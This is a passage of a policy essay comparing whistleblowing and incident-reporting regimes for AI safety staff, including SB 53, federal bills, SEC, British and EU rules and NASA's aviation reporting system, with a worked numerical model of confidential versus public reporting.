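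LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The employee can also sue, and LawAI accepts that damages might deter a company more than the fine. Damages would help the evaluator less than someone who had lost her job, because she gave up her salary voluntarily. She would have to show that the company had harmed her in some other way, such as by giving her a bad reference or blocking a sale of her shares.

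### Whether anyone can act on the report

LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a convincing report describes a catastrophic danger but no violation of the law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The officials could pass the report on, but unlike the European Commission, they might not be able to order the missing week of tests.

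Ganz and Koch also object that SB 53 puts too much of the burden on employees. Developers must report critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, but they don't have to report a specific danger as soon as they discover it. Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will use its powers to demand more detailed risk assessments. This may be optimistic, because the statute tells the office to create a way for companies to submit their summaries but doesn't expressly let it decide what the assessments must cover.

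Employees seem to have little faith in the government's expertise. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded, in which every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and it makes a great difference. If ten randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence, the true share of confident employees could still plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. With 100 respondents, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent. The formula is

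upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of respondents and the limit is at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The survey may not have been random either, since people who distrust the government have more reason to answer a whistleblower group. It is fair evidence that some employees doubt the government, but not that nearly all of them do.

California's Attorney General's office has announced that it is recruiting an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch. The state's Office of Emergency Services has hired Michael Chen, one of the 13 writers of *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026). This is a modest start for a state that is home to most of the leading American AI developers.

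The Carnegie report gives the best reply to SB 53's critics. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and officials checking their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step", and calls for California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says that how the state triages incident information is an early choice that will affect how it manages risks for years. This is a reasonable defence of a law that requires little of companies at first. But it depends on officials being able to check the companies' claims, and confidential reports from employees will help with that only if the state has staff who can interpret them.

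### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A departing employee may find New York's older whistleblower law more useful than its AI law. The older law covers contractors and employees, expressly including former employees, and LawAI notes that it protects warnings of significant harm to even a single person. Under that law, the evaluator could have reported a danger that broke no law to a public body without estimating whether 51 people might die. She would still have needed evidence that the danger was real, and the law protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, not to newspapers. In Illinois, a court may have to decide whether publication is protected.

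### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees in every state similar protection if Congress passed it. It would also cover former employees and contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out or doesn't mention. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss as recipients of protected reports. According to Legal 500, the bill would treat a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as an "AI violation" and give people six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no awards like the SEC's.

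A worker who won a retaliation case could get her job back and receive double the pay she lost. If the award counted only the cash part of an Anthropic engineer's median pay, it would come to roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for a year out of work. That would deter a company far more than a $10,000 fine, but again it would do less for someone who had resigned.

The bill has support from both parties and 22 outside groups, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It is still in the Senate's health and labour committee, with no sign of progress since Grassley tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent in September.

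| Law or bill | Who may receive a protected report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | A supervisor or a public body | In force |
| Illinois's AI law | The official summary names nobody | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss | Pending |
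| FRONTIER Act | None among the main duties its sponsors list | Pending |

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, could weaken SB 53. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk lists the affected areas as risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection is not one of them, so California's ban on retaliation might survive. But if federal rules replaced California's duties to publish and follow a framework, an employee would have to report a breach of the federal rules instead, probably under California's general whistleblower law.

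According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not the developer had broken a rule. California has no such power. With it, the Secretary could act on a confidential warning about a danger that broke no law. Legisletter's list of recipients for the whistleblower bill doesn't include the Commerce Department, so it is unclear whether an employee who wrote directly to the department would be protected, and Congress would need to make the two bills match.

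An earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains both kinds of measure. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, it would protect whistleblowers and make large developers hire independent auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to a company's records and staff, so they could check an account like the evaluator's against the test logs. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates models. The money could pay for many more experts than California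 has announced.

None of this was close to passing by early December. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a joint safety bill before the election. The new Congress may be more interested. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, won a House seat in November, and his proposals include federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

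## The same statement sent by each route

Legislators wrote none of these rules for someone like the evaluator who resigned over the shortened cyber test. Some rules would make a sentence or two of her account public, and others would send the whole file to an official without publishing any of it. The table compares the main regimes with the voluntary posts of 2024 to 2026.

| Route | Who writes | Who reads | Delay | What may stay out | Protection for the writer | Who must respond |
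|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary post or essay | The leaver | Anyone | None | Anything | Little in American law | Nobody |
| Change of auditor (SEC) | The company, then the auditor | Anyone | Four business days, and up to ten more for the auditor's letter | The reasons and the evidence | None special | The company must ask the auditor for a letter |
| Director's resignation over a disagreement (SEC) | The company, and the director if she wishes | Anyone | Four business days | Anything she does not put in writing | None special | The company must file any reply she sends |
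| Tip to the SEC | Anyone | SEC staff | None for the SEC; the public may never hear | The writer's name, if a lawyer sends the tip | Secrecy about identity; no contract may block the tip | Nobody by a set date |
| British auditor's statement | The auditor | Shareholders and bondholders, then anyone | About four weeks for the public | Needlessly defamatory matter, if a judge agrees | Only a judge can block it | The company must circulate it or go to court |
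| British auditor's notice | The auditor | The FCA or the PRA | None for the regulator | Whatever the auditor thinks the regulator need not know | A good-faith notice breaks no duty of confidence | Nobody by a set date |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A current or former worker | An authority, then anyone in some cases | Usually three to six months before publication | Details not needed to expose the breach | Ban on retaliation; the employer must justify any harm | The authority, within three or six months |
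| California's SB 53 | A safety employee | The Attorney General, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | None for officials | Whatever the writer omits | Ban on retaliation, but unclear for leavers | Only the developer, for reports through its own channel |

### What arrives

If the evaluator posts her statement publicly, only the first part is reasonably safe to include. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover publication, so a careful lawyer would remove the scores and the prompts, and the evaluator would probably remove her colleagues' names on her own. Readers would get a paragraph of disagreement without evidence, which is what critics disliked about Jacob Coxon's posts.

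Under a rule modelled on the one for auditor changes, the company would have to report that it ended the test after two of the planned three weeks and that she objected, and she would confirm or dispute the report. Readers could give that report more weight than anything she wrote alone. The existing rule for directors would not apply, because she did not sit on the board.

The SEC could receive all three parts but could use them only if the developer had misled investors about its testing. California's Attorney General could also receive them but may have no power to order the missing week of tests. The European AI Office has that power, but American immunity might not cover her if she sent her prompts to that office.

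The British auditor's route, which uses two documents, suits her statement best. The paragraph of disagreement would reach the public after about four weeks, and the technical details and names would go to the regulator at once. British law requires this of auditors but not of AI evaluators, so she would need a new rule to use this route.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 safety staff leave AI developers over several years, and that 50 of the departures (5 per cent) follow a serious problem that the company has hidden. If the only route is confidential, 80 per cent of those 50 report the problem, and 5 per cent of the other 950 raise a false alarm. If the only route is public, people in both groups have more to lose by speaking, so the shares fall to 30 per cent and 1 per cent.

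Let *h* be the share of departures that follow a hidden problem, *s* the share of those leavers who report it, and *f* the share of the other leavers who raise a false alarm. The chance that a given report is right is

*hs* ÷ (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The confidential route produces 40 true reports and 47.5 false ones, so 46 per cent are true. The public route produces 15 true reports and 9.5 false ones, so 61 per cent are true. A reader should therefore trust a published warning more than an official should trust a confidential one. But 4.0 per cent of all departures lead to a true report by the confidential route, and only 1.5 per cent by the public route. If people have to publish, 35 of the 50 problems go unreported, compared with 10 if they can write privately.

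A true report helps only if someone acts on it. If the regulator acts on a share *c* of the true reports it receives, and publication brings action on a share *d* of the true statements, the confidential route gets more problems acted on when

40*c* > 15*d*, or *c* ÷ *d* > 0.375

Reporting to the regulator is therefore the better route as long as the regulator acts on true reports at more than 37.5 per cent of the rate at which publication brings action. If publication brings action half the time, the regulator has to act on more than 18.75 per cent of true reports.

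### When the answer changes

The next table varies one input at a time. Its last column gives the regulator's break-even point as a percentage of the rate at which publication leads to action.

| Change to the example | Confidential reports that are right | Public reports that are right | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 61% | 37.5% |
| Hidden problems precede 1% of departures | 14% | 23% | 37.5% |
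| Hidden problems precede 20% of departures | 80% | 88% | 37.5% |
| 2% of other leavers raise a false alarm in confidence | 68% | 61% | 37.5% |
| 60% of those who know of a problem publish it | 46% | 76% | 75% |
| 40% of those who know of a problem report it in confidence | 30% | 61% | 75% |
| 20% of those who know of a problem report it in confidence | 17% | 61% | 150% |

The break-even point depends on how many more people will speak in private than in public. How common hidden problems are doesn't affect it, because that changes the number of true reports on both routes by the same proportion, but it greatly affects how far anyone should believe a report. In the last row, fewer employees write to the regulator than would have published, because they have so little faith in it. To break even, reporting to the regulator would then have to lead to action on true reports 1.5 times as often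 as publishing does.

The example also treats the regulator's rate of action as fixed, although false alarms take up its time. Suppose the regulator can assess only 20 reports for every 1,000 departures, picks them at random, and acts on every true one it finds. With the original figures, it acts on about nine problems, while publication leads to action on 7.5 if it works half the time. If the share of false alarms among the other leavers rises from 5 to 7 per cent, the regulator no longer acts on more problems than publication would resolve, and at 10 per cent it acts on only about six. Good triage would help, since staff who can recognise a weak report do not have to pick at random.

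It is hard to put real figures for action into this formula. The FCA took significant action on about 5 per cent of the whistleblowing reports it closed in 2025/26. If 46 per cent of those reports were true, and the FCA acted only on true ones, it took significant action on about 10 per cent of true reports. By the break-even formula, publication would do better only if it led to equally significant action on more than about 27 per cent of true statements. That seems a lot to expect from a newspaper essay, though less so if the essay concerns a listed company, whose shareholders can sell their shares. If a letter asking for information counts as action, the FCA's rate is far higher, but so is the rate for publication, because senators also send such letters.

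A false alarm can also do more harm when it is public, because the accusation can damage a company and its employees before anyone has checked it. The confidential route produces five times as many false alarms in the original example, but if each public one does more than five times as much harm as a confidential one, the public route's false alarms do more harm in total.

### For openness

The best reason to publish is that outsiders can then check on the regulator. While the SEC was mishandling Harry Markopolos's warnings, Bernard Madoff told customers that the agency had examined him. If the regulator in the worked example in fact almost never acts, only outsiders who can read the reports are likely to find out in time.

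A closed process also leaves no record for later. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer held for senators in 2023. Technology executives attended, but neither the public nor the press could assess their claims, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped to stall several AI bills. That is hard to show, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, but their complaint about the missing record is valid either way. A confidential reporting system could create the same problem, with officials basing policy on reports that nobody else can examine.

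Supporters of confidentiality can reply that outsiders don't need to read the reports to check the regulator, because the regulator can publish counts and outcomes, as the FCA does, and an inspector can check the files for mistakes. I think these safeguards are good enough for most reports but not for the most important one. Markopolos's warnings would have appeared in the SEC's count only as three more complaints, and the inspector general didn't examine them until after the fraud had collapsed.

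### For confidence

Private reports can include more detail and are safer to write. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent harmed their careers. Only 13 per cent reported anonymously. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the figures are a fair guide to what the evaluator would risk by publishing, but a less reliable guide to the risks of writing privately to an agency.

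Secrecy protects her less if the company can guess who wrote the statement, and the extra detail is useful only to an official who understands it. Whistleblowers also tend to give up on recipients inside their organisation. Half of the people in the 30 cases first reported to someone outside it, and more than 80 per cent had done so by their last report. This suggests that an ignored whistleblower will look for another reader. It is not evidence that people prefer publicity, because an outside recipient can be a regulator as well as a newspaper. A rule can set in advance who the next reader should be and what that reader may see.

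### A public notice with a sealed annex

The simplest way to combine the two routes is to use two documents, as the British auditor does. The evaluator would publish her paragraph and put the test scores, prompts and names in an annex that only the regulator could open. Her former employer could ask a judge or the regulator to move a sentence from the public notice to the annex, but could not remove it. This is stricter on developers than California's rule on safety frameworks, under which the developer makes its own redactions and has to justify them afterwards.

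If people filed an annex only when they had something serious to add, readers would treat the words "annex filed" as an accusation, and the company would have to answer a charge it could not see. If every leaver had to file one, even to report nothing, filing would no longer expose the writer, but the public would no longer learn anything from the fact that one was filed. For safety staff, I would require an annex from everyone who leaves, because the notice already gives readers a signal and the evaluator's colleagues have not agreed to take any risk.

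### Delayed release

A second design is to publish the whole statement later. Delay reduces the risk of publishing the prompts, which stop being useful to attackers once the developer has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model. It may also protect the writer, who could have sold her shares and settled into another job by then. It doesn't reliably protect the colleagues she names, since they might still work for the company two years later.

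A fixed period would therefore be too long for some parts and too short for others. It would be better to release the paragraph immediately, the prompts once they no longer work, and the names only if the people concerned consent. Someone other than the developer would have to confirm that the prompts no longer work, because the developer could otherwise keep them secret by never quite finishing the repair.

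Delay disadvantages anyone who relies on the company. If the regulator did nothing during the delay, users of the evaluator's model would be in the same position as Super Micro's investors before the auditor's warning became public.

### Publication after a missed deadline

The European Union lets a whistleblower publish if the authority fails to take appropriate action in time. The worked example shows the advantage of this rule. Suppose the regulator acts on 12 of the 40 true reports (30 per cent) by the deadline, leaving 28 people without action. In the original example, 15 people were willing to publish. If all 15 are among the 40 who report in confidence, they make up 37.5 per cent of that group, and at the same rate about ten of the 28 would also publish. If publication works half the time, about five more problems are dealt with. The total is then 17, compared with 12 by the confidential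 route alone and 7.5 by the public route alone.

The gain depends on people being willing to publish after months of waiting. Legal protection might make them more willing than they were in the original example, but a whistleblower who got a hurried reply on the last day would still have to judge whether the reply left her free to publish.

A stricter rule could take that decision away from her by requiring the regulator to publish her paragraph on the last day, unless it had opened an investigation or given her written reasons for closing the case. She would not have to break any confidence, and the regulator would have to explain its own delay.

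### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The longest-running precedent for publishing summaries without names comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. Accounts differ on who received the warning. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline shared it only with its own pilots. The pilots' association AOPA writes that United Airlines did report the incident, but that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know what to do with the information.

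The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it but agrees not to seek the reports or anything that could identify the people in them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions the system as an example for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, draws the broader lesson that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate bodies. Otherwise, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

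Each report has a strip at the top with the writer's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They may phone the writer to clarify something. They then remove everything that could identify anyone, return the strip to the writer as a receipt, and destroy the original. This makes a confidential report anonymous. The most useful reports go into a database that anyone can search. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline at the same time.

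Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who broke a rule by accident pays no fine and keeps their licence if they reported the incident to NASA within ten days and have not broken a rule in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. Reports of crimes and accidents are not protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

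This combination has attracted more than 2.3 million reports to NASA since 1976, including 106,087 in 2023. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 246 reports. Some fixes are small, such as Los Angeles airport's agreement, after an alert in 2023, to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. ASRS also contributed to an industry-wide change, the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

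The system has too few staff for the volume of reports it receives. Its director, who retired in 2018, told the news organization InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed all the reports, but only 20 per cent went through the full process that ends in the public database. Funding had been flat since 1997.

NASA also has no power to correct a hazard itself. Ellis and Hicken (2026), in *‘Please do something’*, found at least a dozen reports about LaGuardia Airport from the two years before March 2026, when an airliner struck a fire truck there and two pilots died. A controller had cleared the truck to cross the runway. In July 2024 a co-pilot had reported that controllers cleared his plane to cross a runway while another aircraft was landing. Reporters found these warnings in the public database within a day of the crash, which they could not have done with tips to the SEC.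 But new reports take months to appear there, and regulators have not necessarily verified them. The warnings don't show that the FAA ignored anything, because a busy airport will have reports of near misses whether or not a crash follows.

### What the aviation model leaves out

The evaluator's complaint is a poor fit for this system. A system like ASRS works best for honest mistakes, such as an engineer accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet. She is accusing a manager of a deliberate decision, and slides by NASA (2017) state that ASRS is not for whistleblowing or enforcement. By the time the FAA heard about a similar decision at an airline, NASA would have removed the airline's name and destroyed the original report. An AI agency that received reports this way could not go back to the evaluator with questions, and it would not know which company's logs to demand.

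The reward for reporting would also need to change. A pilot reports partly to protect a licence. The evaluator has no licence and broke no rule, so she would gain more from immunity against a company lawsuit for revealing its secrets.

For accidental errors and near misses, though, an AI version could fill a gap. Joe Benton called for reports of near misses when he left Anthropic, and the staff best placed to write those reports may have caused some of the near misses. Reporting could be compulsory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, points out that the European Union's aviation rules require both reporting and the removal of names, and do not punish people for honest mistakes.

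### Why small teams are easy to identify

Removing a name protects a pilot because many other pilots could have written the same report. Suppose 500 pilots flew past a confusing sign in a month, and the airline thinks one of them, a known complainer, is eight times as likely to have reported it as each of the others. The chance that he wrote the report is 8 ÷ (8 + 499), or less than 2 per cent.

Now suppose that five people knew about the shortened cyber test, and the company thinks the one who resigned is eight times as likely to have reported it as each of the four who stayed. The company would then put the chance that she wrote the report at 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or 67 per cent. The agency has removed her name just as carefully, but her former manager can still be fairly confident that she wrote it, and her four colleagues are under suspicion too.

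ASRS also removes company names, which would help less in AI because there are so few companies. In January 2026 LawAI could publicly identify only two companies that met California's definition of a frontier developer, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the definition of a large one. If an official summary that month had described a problem at "a large frontier developer", every informed reader would have known it meant OpenAI. More companies have probably qualified since.

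*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that public reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each contains enough cases. An agency that received 60 reports a year and wanted at least ten in each category could have no more than six categories. The evaluator's report might be one of ten under "testing", next to reports of a mislabelled spreadsheet and a concealed failure. A legislator could see that complaints about testing were common, but an investor could not tell which company to avoid. NASA has enough reports to be specific and still protect the writer.

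An agency could pool several years of reports or combine its figures with those of other countries, but readers would wait longer or learn less about their own country. Even requiring every departing employee to write would not hide who described a test that only five people knew about. For a team that small, the agency can safely publish the number of reports and what it did about them, but should keep the accounts in the sealed annex.
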